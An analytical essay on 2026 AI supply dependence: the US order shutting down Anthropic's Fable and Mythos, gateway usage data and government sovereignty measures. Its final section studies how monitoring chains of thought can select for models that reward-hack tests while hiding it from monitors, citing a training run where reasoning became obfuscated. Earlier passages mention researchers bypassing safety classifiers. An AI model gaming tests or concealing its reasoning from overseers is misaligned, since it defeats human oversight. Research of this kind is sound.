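Anthropic did most of this with Fable 5, one of the two models it later withdrew. It kept customers' data for 30 days to help it find misuse, a policy it admitted hurt it with customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how smaller AI systems called *classifiers* check each exchange and block help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. When researchers found a way past these safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks that stops their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. For an honest customer, the stored data and mistaken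 refusals are part of m, the burden of being watched.

Logging matters most when refusal fails, as it did with the hackers Anthropic caught in September 2025. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't log or refuse requests to that copy. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but users can retrain their copies to remove the refusals. If the developer later publishes a safer version, users can keep running the old one.

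The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government testers published the results of the simulated attack that K3's safeguards had failed to prevent. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

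For that comparison, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards. The public versions have these safeguards on and would often refuse to help an attacker, so the gap between them and K3 would be smaller for an attacker in practice. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the test didn't measure how K3 would do against a well-protected company. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the British institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's strongest hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards.

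Many customers who use open-weight models still depend on a provider, because they send their requests to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own servers, where the company can log the requests or cut the customer off. But a customer who loses access can find another company that hosts the same model, or download it. A cut-off would therefore do much less harm, so L is low even if q isn't.

### The order of 12 June

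Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was for general use and had the stronger safeguards, while a few partners got Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular leading AI model on national security grounds.

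The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order denied foreigners little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it says government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

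Customers also had to guess what the order meant for other American models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people in the industry saw it as further punishment for Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from an extreme view of national security. If the government was targeting only Anthropic, a worried customer could move to OpenAI. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as DW reported, which made depending on any leading American model look riskier.

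On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic announced several commitments at the same time, though it didn't call them conditions. It would let the government test its most important new models and their safeguards before release, and would report significant jailbreaks quickly. It would also give staff and computing power to joint research and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Neither side has said publicly whether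 the controls would have ended without these commitments.

Anthropic, the overseen party in this dispute, complied and accepted closer oversight. As an American company, it couldn't easily move its staff, servers and customers out of reach of American law, but its customers could leave Anthropic much more easily.

### What users lost for 18 days

Fable had been available for less than four days when the order came, so few customers can have built much on it. Most could return to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. They lost 18 days of whatever advantage Fable had over Opus. An order that also covered Opus would have been a far harder test of whether customers stay.

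The company Vercel runs a *gateway*, a service through which developers can send requests to many AI models. In Fable's first four days, developers sent it 22 requests through the gateway for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). That is a quick start, but many of those requests may have been trials.

Large users of the gateway already had alternatives. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) shows that, in the month before the order, most applications with more than a million requests used at least 11 models. Losing one model is much less serious for such a customer than for a customer whose product depends on that model. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies could face interruptions if their software automatically adopted the latest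 model.

The order may have changed customers' expectations more than it disrupted their work. Before June, an overnight government ban on a commercial AI model was only a theoretical possibility. A customer who had put q, the yearly chance of a cut-off, at 1% might reasonably have raised it to 5% or 10%. That could change which supplier the customer chose for the next year, even if it didn't change which model they used in June.

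### What tokens measure

Gateways measure use in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Providers usually charge per million tokens and count both the user's text and the model's answer. An AI agent that fixes a program may read the same files dozens of times, so it can use many more tokens than someone who asks a single question.

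A model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of spending. In June, open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for just under 4% of spending. Suppose customers bought 100 million tokens for $100. The 29 million open-weight tokens would cost about $4, or 14 cents per million, and the other 71 million would cost about $96, or $1.35 per million. A customer who moves routine work such as sorting emails to a cheap model therefore shifts many tokens but little spending.

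The price per token can also be a poor guide to the cost of a job. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the shutdown, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000. GLM is cheaper for that work only if its price per token is less than about 38% of GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8 used 41,000 tokens, so GLM keeps nearly all its price advantage over that model.

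Neither Vercel nor OpenRouter, a larger marketplace of the same kind, represents the whole market, because their customers are developers who want to switch easily between models. Many large companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't use a gateway, so the data also leave out the users who have left most completely. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and says he hasn't seen the big cloud companies publish usage by type of model.

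### Open-weight models were already gaining

The table shows the figures for Vercel's gateway. The spending shares use the published price of each model.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | DeepSeek's share of tokens | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | Under 1% | |
| May | At least 17% | Under 4% | 17% | DeepSeek releases V4 |
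| June | 29% | Under 4% | 22.6% | Order on 12 June, GLM-5.2 on 16 June |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | About 25% | Fable returns, Kimi K3 on 16 July |

Vercel didn't publish the total open-weight share for May, but DeepSeek alone had 17%. The other open-weight developers had a little over 6% between them in June. If they had the same share in May, the total that month was about 23%, and two thirds of the rise between April and June came before June. The June figure also includes 11 days before the order.

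DeepSeek grew in May because it launched V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, which Vercel says was 20 to 50 times cheaper than comparable Anthropic models. Vercel thinks the model also had to be good enough for customers, because earlier cheap models had never gained so much use. By the end of May, DeepSeek was processing almost half the tokens that coding agents used on the gateway.

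The change came even earlier on OpenRouter. Among the ten largest developers there, closed models led by about 60% to 40% in March, and by mid-June the proportions had reversed, according to *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models led for 30 weeks in a row up to 22 November, so their run must have begun in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the order. Most of the popular Chinese models on OpenRouter are open-weight, though not every Chinese model is.

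Some companies had built products on open-weight models before the June order. In March, Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model it based on Kimi K2.5. The order can't have prompted that choice, though Cursor may already have worried about depending on its rivals.

### Did users leave Anthropic for GLM?

*Quantitative Analysis* makes the most detailed case that the order helped open-weight models. It compares weekly traffic for eight vendors on OpenRouter and concludes that GLM, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share Anthropic lost. The table gives the paper's figures, with the Chinese vendors combined.

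| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | GLM | All five Chinese vendors, including GLM | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% | 4.5% |

GLM gained 6.7 points, but the Chinese vendors as a group ended the month with a slightly smaller share than before the order. GLM's gain seems to have come mainly from other Chinese models, especially DeepSeek. If the order had sent many users from American models to Chinese ones, the Chinese vendors' combined share should have risen.

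The daily figures also suggest that GLM's traffic grew because of its new release. The older GLM-5.1 processed about 63 billion tokens a day in the first days of June, and only 50 billion on Monday 15 June, the first working day after Fable disappeared. GLM's traffic hardly responded in the three days after the ban, but it jumped within hours of Z.ai announcing GLM-5.2 on Tuesday and reached 600 billion tokens on Wednesday. GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to replace Fable, so its flat traffic over the weekend doesn't prove that nobody was looking for an alternative.

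GLM-5.2 would have attracted users even without the order. Vercel puts its price at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's. GLM-5.2's daily volume on Vercel's gateway grew about 50-fold between its arrival on 16 June and the end of the month. The order may have helped by removing a strong competitor and making reporters more interested in Chinese models, but these data don't show how much of the growth came from the order and how much from the appeal of a good, cheap product.

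Anthropic lost share compared with the week of Fable's release. But it still processed about a fifth more tokens in late June than in the week before the release, because OpenRouter's total traffic had grown.

On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of tokens stayed at 32% in June, while its share of spending fell from 65% to 61%. OpenAI's share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, and open-weight models still received less than 4%. These figures are consistent with OpenAI, another American company, receiving some of the money that would have gone to Fable, but the published data don't track individual customers.

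### What happened after Fable returned

Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway was back at 65% in July, and Fable alone accounted for 13.2%. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) also reports that when Fable came back, its daily volume almost exactly matched the level before the ban, but that nine in ten of the teams using it in July hadn't used it before. This suggests that some earlier users had left.

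That is only weak evidence of users leaving. Suppose 1,000 teams tried Fable in its first four days, all of them came back in July, and 9,000 others tried it for the first time that month. Nine in ten of July's teams would be new, although none had left. But the volume only returned to its old level despite so many new teams, which is harder to explain unless the early users had been testing Fable heavily or some of them stayed away. After 7 July, subscribers also had to buy credits to use Fable, which could have put people off even if they didn't fear another ban.

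Spending on open-weight models also had its first large increase in July, from under 4% to 8.6% of the gateway's total. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for the entire increase. The timing fits a delayed reaction to the shutdown, but Google accounted for most of the spending share that American companies lost, and Anthropic's share rose. If fear of another ban had caused the shift, Anthropic should have lost the most, since its models were the ones the government had banned.

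Customers also often changed models for ordinary reasons. Switching models on Vercel's gateway takes one changed line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Any effect of the shutdown would be hard to detect among so many other changes.

The later increases are larger, and growth before the order explains them less well. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) cites figures from the data company Databricks showing that the open-weight share of business use rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Large companies often need months to approve a new supplier, so a reaction to the June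 shutdown could well appear in the autumn. But Kimi K3 also came out during this time, and the average price of a token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23% in August as customers looked for better value. Nobody has yet separated any delayed effect of the shutdown from the effect of cheaper and better models.

### American companies' spending

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) covers companies that don't necessarily use a gateway. It combines other data with a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, held between 8 and 26 September, according to the Chinese reporter 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Open-weight models' share of these companies' tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of model spending fell from 6% to 4%. Chinese models accounted for 89% of the open-weight spending, and Kimi alone for 61%.

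Usage and spending could move in opposite directions because open-weight prices fell so much. The average price of open-weight models fell from $0.45 to $0.13 per million tokens in a year, according to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026), while 岳 puts closed models at about $0.70. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would cost about 4% of the money, as Menlo found.

Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% over the year that included the shutdown. Menlo invests in Anthropic and has an interest in showing that customers stay, so the estimate deserves some caution. But Vercel, which has no such stake apparent from its data, also found that Anthropic kept most of the spending on Vercel's gateway.

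For much routine work, C in the decision rule was now negative, because open-weight models cost about 80% less. The loss of quality, d, was also fairly small. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by a little over four months, although Mozilla campaigns for open models. A company that only needs a model to summarise customers' emails would probably switch even if it did not fear a cut-off. For difficult coding, d is larger and mistakes do more harm, which may explain why Anthropic still took more than 80% of the spending on coding agents in July.

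Menlo's survey figures on model choice don't show what companies in Europe or Asia bought, so they can't show the order's full effect. Those companies had more reason than American ones to expect another ban because the US government had targeted foreign nationals, and their own governments also reacted strongly.

### Attempts to close the exit

By July, officials in Washington were considering limits on American access to Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July nearly 200 American startups wrote to President Trump, Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The signatories, who included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

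The startups had an obvious interest in cheap models, and people who write such letters tend to predict the worst. But the letter's timing suggests that many of the startups already relied on Chinese models less than six weeks after the order. Few companies could have become so dependent in that time, so most had probably started using the models before the order.

In its September edition, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". A ban would raise s, the expected penalty for leaving. Even the possibility of one makes a Chinese model a less secure alternative for an American company, which could lose permission to use it just as Anthropic's customers lost Fable.

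The government could enforce part of a ban fairly easily by ordering American clouds and gateways to stop offering Chinese models. Copies that companies had already downloaded would be much harder to police, because the government would need to know what was running on private machines. Businesses with investors and large customers would probably obey anyway, since getting caught could hurt them more than switching models would, but criminals wouldn't have the same reason to obey.

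A domestic ban on models like Kimi would also do little to keep foreign customers, whom the June order targeted, on American models. A company in Berlin or Jakarta could still download Kimi or pay a non-American host to run it. American startups, which the order had not targeted, would lose that option.

### Data that could isolate the effect

The best comparison would be between non-American and American customers who used Anthropic's models for similar work before June. DeepSeek's price cuts and the release of GLM-5.2 reached both groups, but the order named only foreign nationals. Suppose that by the end of the year, the share of AI budgets spent on open-weight models rose from 5% to 12% among non-American customers and from 5% to 9% among American customers. The difference-in-differences estimate would be three percentage points.

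That estimate could be too low, because American customers also lost Fable and some may have become more cautious. It could be too high if European customers had other reasons to leave, such as new rules on where they may store data. Researchers could check for this by comparing the two groups' trends before June and looking at whether non-American customers left Anthropic faster than they left Google, whose models the order didn't affect.

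Contracts would be better evidence than token counts. A customer who fears a cut-off might renew for six months instead of two years, ask for the right to leave without penalty, or pay another company to keep a backup model ready. A paid backup would be especially good evidence, because protection is the only reason to buy one. Anthropic and the cloud companies have these contracts but little commercial reason to publish them.

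Vercel could run a smaller test with its existing records by comparing the later choices of teams that used Fable between 9 and 12 June with those of similar teams that had used only Opus. If the Fable teams moved more of their difficult work to open-weight models than the Opus teams did, and kept it there after 1 July, that would be the best evidence so far that losing Fable made users leave.

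## How governments responded to the risk of being cut off

Governments can't replace American AI as quickly as a software company can, because they have to find the money, pass laws and wait for data centres to be built. The G7 leaders met at Évian in France on 15 June 2026, three days after the American order against Fable and Mythos. Six of the seven countries had nothing comparable of their own to switch to. Since then, US allies have asked Washington for better terms while continuing with building programmes that mostly began before the order.

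### The "trusted partner" idea

At the summit's opening dinner, delegates spoke to Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats said these could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). On the last day, the leaders issued a joint statement promising closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI (B.T., 2026, *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*). The G7 has no formal powers, and the trusted-partner scheme was still under discussion.

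The phrase came up again on 26 June, when the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners", and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The order ended four days later, but Reiners wrote in October that American controls on leading models had only tightened since the G7 talks.

The allies talked publicly about independence, but they also wanted more American AI. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the order showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Yet no European bank had access to Mythos at the time, and the EU was asking for access to study the model's security implications.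 Carney also said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", which a country can get either by building its own models or by securing a reliable supply of someone else's.

### Pax Silica without a guarantee

The EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June, while Fable was still switched off. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. Reiners reports that Viola first asked for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, and that he did not get it.

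France had earlier called the alliance an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report quoted in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. France held up the EU's membership until it got informal assurances about what Washington wouldn't demand. The EU then signed without any assurance about what Washington would supply.

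Joining committed the EU to little, since the declaration isn't legally binding, according to the Commission. In November the US tried to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared the pact would limit their freedom to make their own rules, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). On 15 November the US and nine other countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Britain among the signatories, but not the EU. The Financial Times expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within days, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

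In a declaration on AI security, the U.S. and nine other countries promise to protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer and to avoid relying too heavily on single suppliers. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes five working groups but no treaty obligations. The declaration therefore can't oblige Washington to keep supplying a model, even though the allies have promised to help protect American technology.

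Reiners describes Canada and the EU in October as also looking to band together, both to gain bargaining power and to explore alternatives to American AI. Gaining bargaining power requires little more than a common position, but exploring alternatives would require a shared budget for chips and staff.

### European and British budgets

The main programmes were announced more than a week before the June order, so the order didn't start them. The European Commission presented a "tech sovereignty" package, including plans to boost European AI, in the first days of June. Canada announced its plan to help "middle powers" develop an alternative to the big AI companies that same week. New EU laws need the approval of the European Parliament and national governments, which usually takes more than a year.

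The EU's largest programme, InvestAI, dates from February 2025. It aims to raise €200bn in public and private money and to support *gigafactories*, data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski mention four or five gigafactories. By October 2026 the Commission was planning up to seven and expected to choose their builders in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

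If Europe built all seven planned sites at that size, they would together hold 700,000 chips. That is only about a quarter more than one American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, which already has about 550,000 and a stated path to a million. The seven sites would cost $21bn to $35bn at Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of $3bn to $5bn for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Europe would still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's.

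Britain has delivered more so far, on a smaller scale. It has committed £2bn to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (21 billion billion operations a second) within a year of January 2025, mainly because of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. All of that capacity, running continuously at full rated speed, would take a year and a half to complete the training run of 10²⁷ operations in the earlier example. In practice it would take several times as long. Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a leading model uses 25 to 35 times as much.

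The British government began a £500m investment programme for domestic AI companies in April 2026. In June it published a £1.1bn hardware plan, which includes a £750m national supercomputer due in 2030. A group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI and plans to release it in late 2026. *Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) compares the European and British measures with a revenue gap of $2tn.

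Fear of a cut-off may also have played a part. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential access for 18 close allies and caps on imported computing power for most others. Some American allies were in the middle tier and protested. The Trump administration withdrew the rules that May, before most of them took effect, but by then European governments had seen that the United States was prepared to ration AI even among its allies.

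Governments had other motives too. A government might build a gigafactory as industrial policy, for the jobs and the research, even if it trusted the US government completely. Spare capacity that a government pays for and hardly uses would be better evidence that it fears being cut off.

### Why full independence is out of reach for most states

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey concluded in August 2026 that it isn't realistic for a country with little AI of its own to keep up with the leaders. The US and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading models, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. There are no models in the top fifty from Mistral, the French company whose chief executive joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the G7 lunch.

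Rising cost is the main obstacle to a government training its own leading model. The cost of hardware and energy for such a model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and should pass $1bn by 2027. If a run costs $1bn that year and the trend continues, a leading model's run in 2030 will cost nearly $14bn. A government would also need researchers it can't easily hire and a power supply that takes years to build.

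However, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same performance takes an eighth of the computing power, even on the same chips. A determined state can therefore always obtain an older model, but Woodward and Rogoyski worry that its adversaries will have a newer one.

Large budgets haven't made governments independent of foreign technology. An index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and that four fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148bn in AI since early 2024 and has produced its own open-weight models. It still relies on American chips, and to get them it accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China.

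### Running models at home, reserves and pooling

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper measures that would make a cut-off less harmful. Their cost estimates are only rough.

| Measure | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight or licensed models in domestic data centres | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign service |
| Adapting open-weight models to national needs | Under $10m per model | Neglect by the global market |
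| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what is available |
| Legal control over data | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive information |

The first of these measures offers the most protection against a cut-off. A health ministry that can move its work from an American service to a model in its own data centre loses some quality but keeps working. In the decision rule, this lowers L, the loss from a cut-off, and leaves q unchanged. The ministry still needs imported chips, but an export ban would stop only new deliveries. Unlike access to Fable, installed chips would keep working, provided they contain no hidden means of disabling them.

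A government also needs a model to run. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing a model's weights domestically instead of relying on a company that hosts them, because a host can lose permission to offer the model. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from publishing new models. Running the weights takes hardware too, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3. At the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an Nvidia B300, 64 chips would cost about $2.6m. Most governments could afford that, though they would need many such installations to serve a whole civil service.

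Smaller states can share the expense. India got a supercomputer in 2026 with Emirati money and American chips, and the EU's gigafactories are also based on sharing the expense. But pooling creates a new dependence on the partners, who have to agree on who may use the machine when everyone needs it at once.

The usefulness of these reserves would depend on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski think older models can handle much of cyber defence, including sorting through logs and reviewing code, but they call this capability "a floor, not parity". They therefore also want governments to negotiate for continued access to the best models, with published criteria for any restriction and consultation beforehand. They consider Britain's remaining exposure mainly diplomatic.

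The evidence for how badly states need these measures is weaker than the case for adopting them. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they generalise from a single shutdown. Access returned within weeks, and American AI companies earn more and more from foreign customers, which gives Washington a reason to be careful. They answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. That seems reasonable, and the basic measures are inexpensive enough for a government to be worthwhile even if another shutdown is fairly unlikely.

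### When the dependent party was the US government

The Pentagon feared being cut off by an American company. After a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, the government designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, a legal finding that lets it keep a supplier's products out of its systems. It made two designations under different laws, and two courts reached different results.

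In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. An appeals court upheld the other on 25 September, accepting that Anthropic's influence over its own model was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

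The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because a government can face a real risk and also use it to punish a critic. The California court considered why the government had acted, while the appeals majority considered whether it was reasonable to fear the danger the government described.

The appeals court's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic. Any developer that trains a model and supplies its updates has similar influence over it. Anthropic differed mainly because it had openly refused certain uses, which gave the Pentagon a reason to raise its estimate of q. A minister in Berlin or Ottawa could reason the same way, and fear both what an American company could do to a model and what Washington could order the company to do.

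The Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors and plans to use four providers. On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that they recommend the same approach to dependent states. The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable and Mythos one week after the memorandum.

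Using several suppliers protects the Pentagon better than it would protect an ally. Suppose each of four providers has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one withdraws is

**1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%**

but the chance that all four do is only about six in a million. The Pentagon would face more frequent small disruptions and almost no risk of losing everything. For a European ministry that buys from the same four companies, the decisions aren't independent, because a single order from Washington could stop all of them.

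That is why Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using suppliers from different producer countries and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. In practice this means one American and one Chinese supplier, but many European governments wouldn't send sensitive data to a Chinese company. A Chinese open-weight model on a European server avoids that problem, though it may still have flaws that its users can't easily find.

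### Did fear produce alternatives or bargaining?

The table compares four cases.

| Dependent party | What it wanted from its supplier | Spending or purchases | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Use of Claude without restrictions | Deals with eight developers | Several American suppliers to replace one |
| EU | Guaranteed access to chips and models | €200bn target, up to seven gigafactories | No guarantee, builders not yet chosen |
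| Britain | Continued access to American models | £2bn for public computing power | More capacity, but no leading model |
| UAE | Chips for a 5-gigawatt campus | About $148bn since early 2024 | A framework agreement, with American conditions |

Only the Pentagon found replacements quickly, because its supplier's rivals already sold comparable models and wanted the contract. Switching mostly required integration work. The Pentagon could also punish its supplier, whereas no ally could punish Washington without unacceptable consequences for itself. The Pentagon changed what it bought for fear of being cut off, but it still depends on American AI companies as a group.

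The other governments mainly bargained, with mixed results. The UAE got its chips by accepting limits on its dealings with China, much as a bank in Clayton and colleagues' model accepts a demand that is less harmful than losing the service. The EU asked for a guarantee but offered to join Pax Silica without insisting on one. It may have had more bargaining power than it used, since leading chipmakers can't do without ASML's machines, though threatening to withhold them would also have hurt ASML, a European company.

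Building and bargaining can support each other. Clayton and colleagues argue that in finance, an alternative with 10% of the market can blunt much of a great power's pressure. Europe's own AI is probably well short of the equivalent, but if the same holds for AI, a modest European capacity could be worth having for its effect on negotiations alone. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, has dismissed Europe's pursuit of tech sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. He might take it more seriously if a European government moved an important service onto a model it runs itself and accepted some loss of quality, a risk the International Criminal Court took when it replaced Microsoft's software.

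## Does monitoring AI agents teach them to hide?

A European ministry that fears losing access to American AI can buy from another supplier or run a model itself. An AI agent has no comparable alternative, because it runs on machines that its developer controls. If it doesn't comply, it can do little except hide its noncompliance. Unlike a government dealing with another government, the developer also trains the agent, so it can change how the agent behaves under observation, sometimes without meaning to.

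Monitoring can lead to hidden misbehaviour in two ways. In *selection*, training penalises the misbehaviour the developer can see, so hidden misbehaviour becomes relatively more common. The model doesn't need to intend this, just as bacteria don't plan to resist an antibiotic. In *strategy*, a model acts differently because it expects someone to watch or stop it. A developer can reduce selection by changing what it penalises, but strategy is harder to deal with because it depends on the model's expectations and goals.

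Much of the evidence concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers typically have another leading model read this reasoning and check the agent's actions. OpenAI found that monitoring only actions and final answers works far less well than reading the reasoning, so monitoring would become much less effective if the reasoning stopped being informative.

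### How selection works

Suppose a model practises on programming problems whose automatic test has a flaw that lets it pass by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In its first 100 attempts, it works honestly 60 times, cheats and mentions it in its reasoning 30 times, and cheats without mentioning it 10 times. Honest attempts pass half the time, and dishonest ones always pass. After each round, training makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to the rewards it earned.

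The developer can ignore the reasoning when giving rewards, or withhold the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The table tracks these invented figures over four rounds, as shares of all attempts.

| Round | Cheating, no penalty | Of which visible | Cheating, with penalty | Of which visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 57% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 73% | 55% | 40% | 0% |
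| 4 | 84% | 63% | 57% | 0% |

With the penalty, the first round rewards 30 honest attempts and 10 silent cheats, so silent cheats make up a quarter of attempts in the second round. The model cheats less in every later round than it would have without the penalty. But the developer sees none of the remaining cheating, which grows after the second round.

Google saw something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small, and Google didn't use it in any product.

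During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

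In a comparable run, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before after Google hid the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about cheating. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra cheating, because training can produce that whenever cheats pass.

### Watching without penalising

In 2025 OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, because the model can learn to hide its intent while still misbehaving. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that a developer who does this is "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking".

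A monitor that only alerts people doesn't teach agents to hide their cheating, because it doesn't change their rewards, so cheating silently earns them no more than cheating openly. In the table's columns without a penalty, three quarters of the cheating stays visible in every round.

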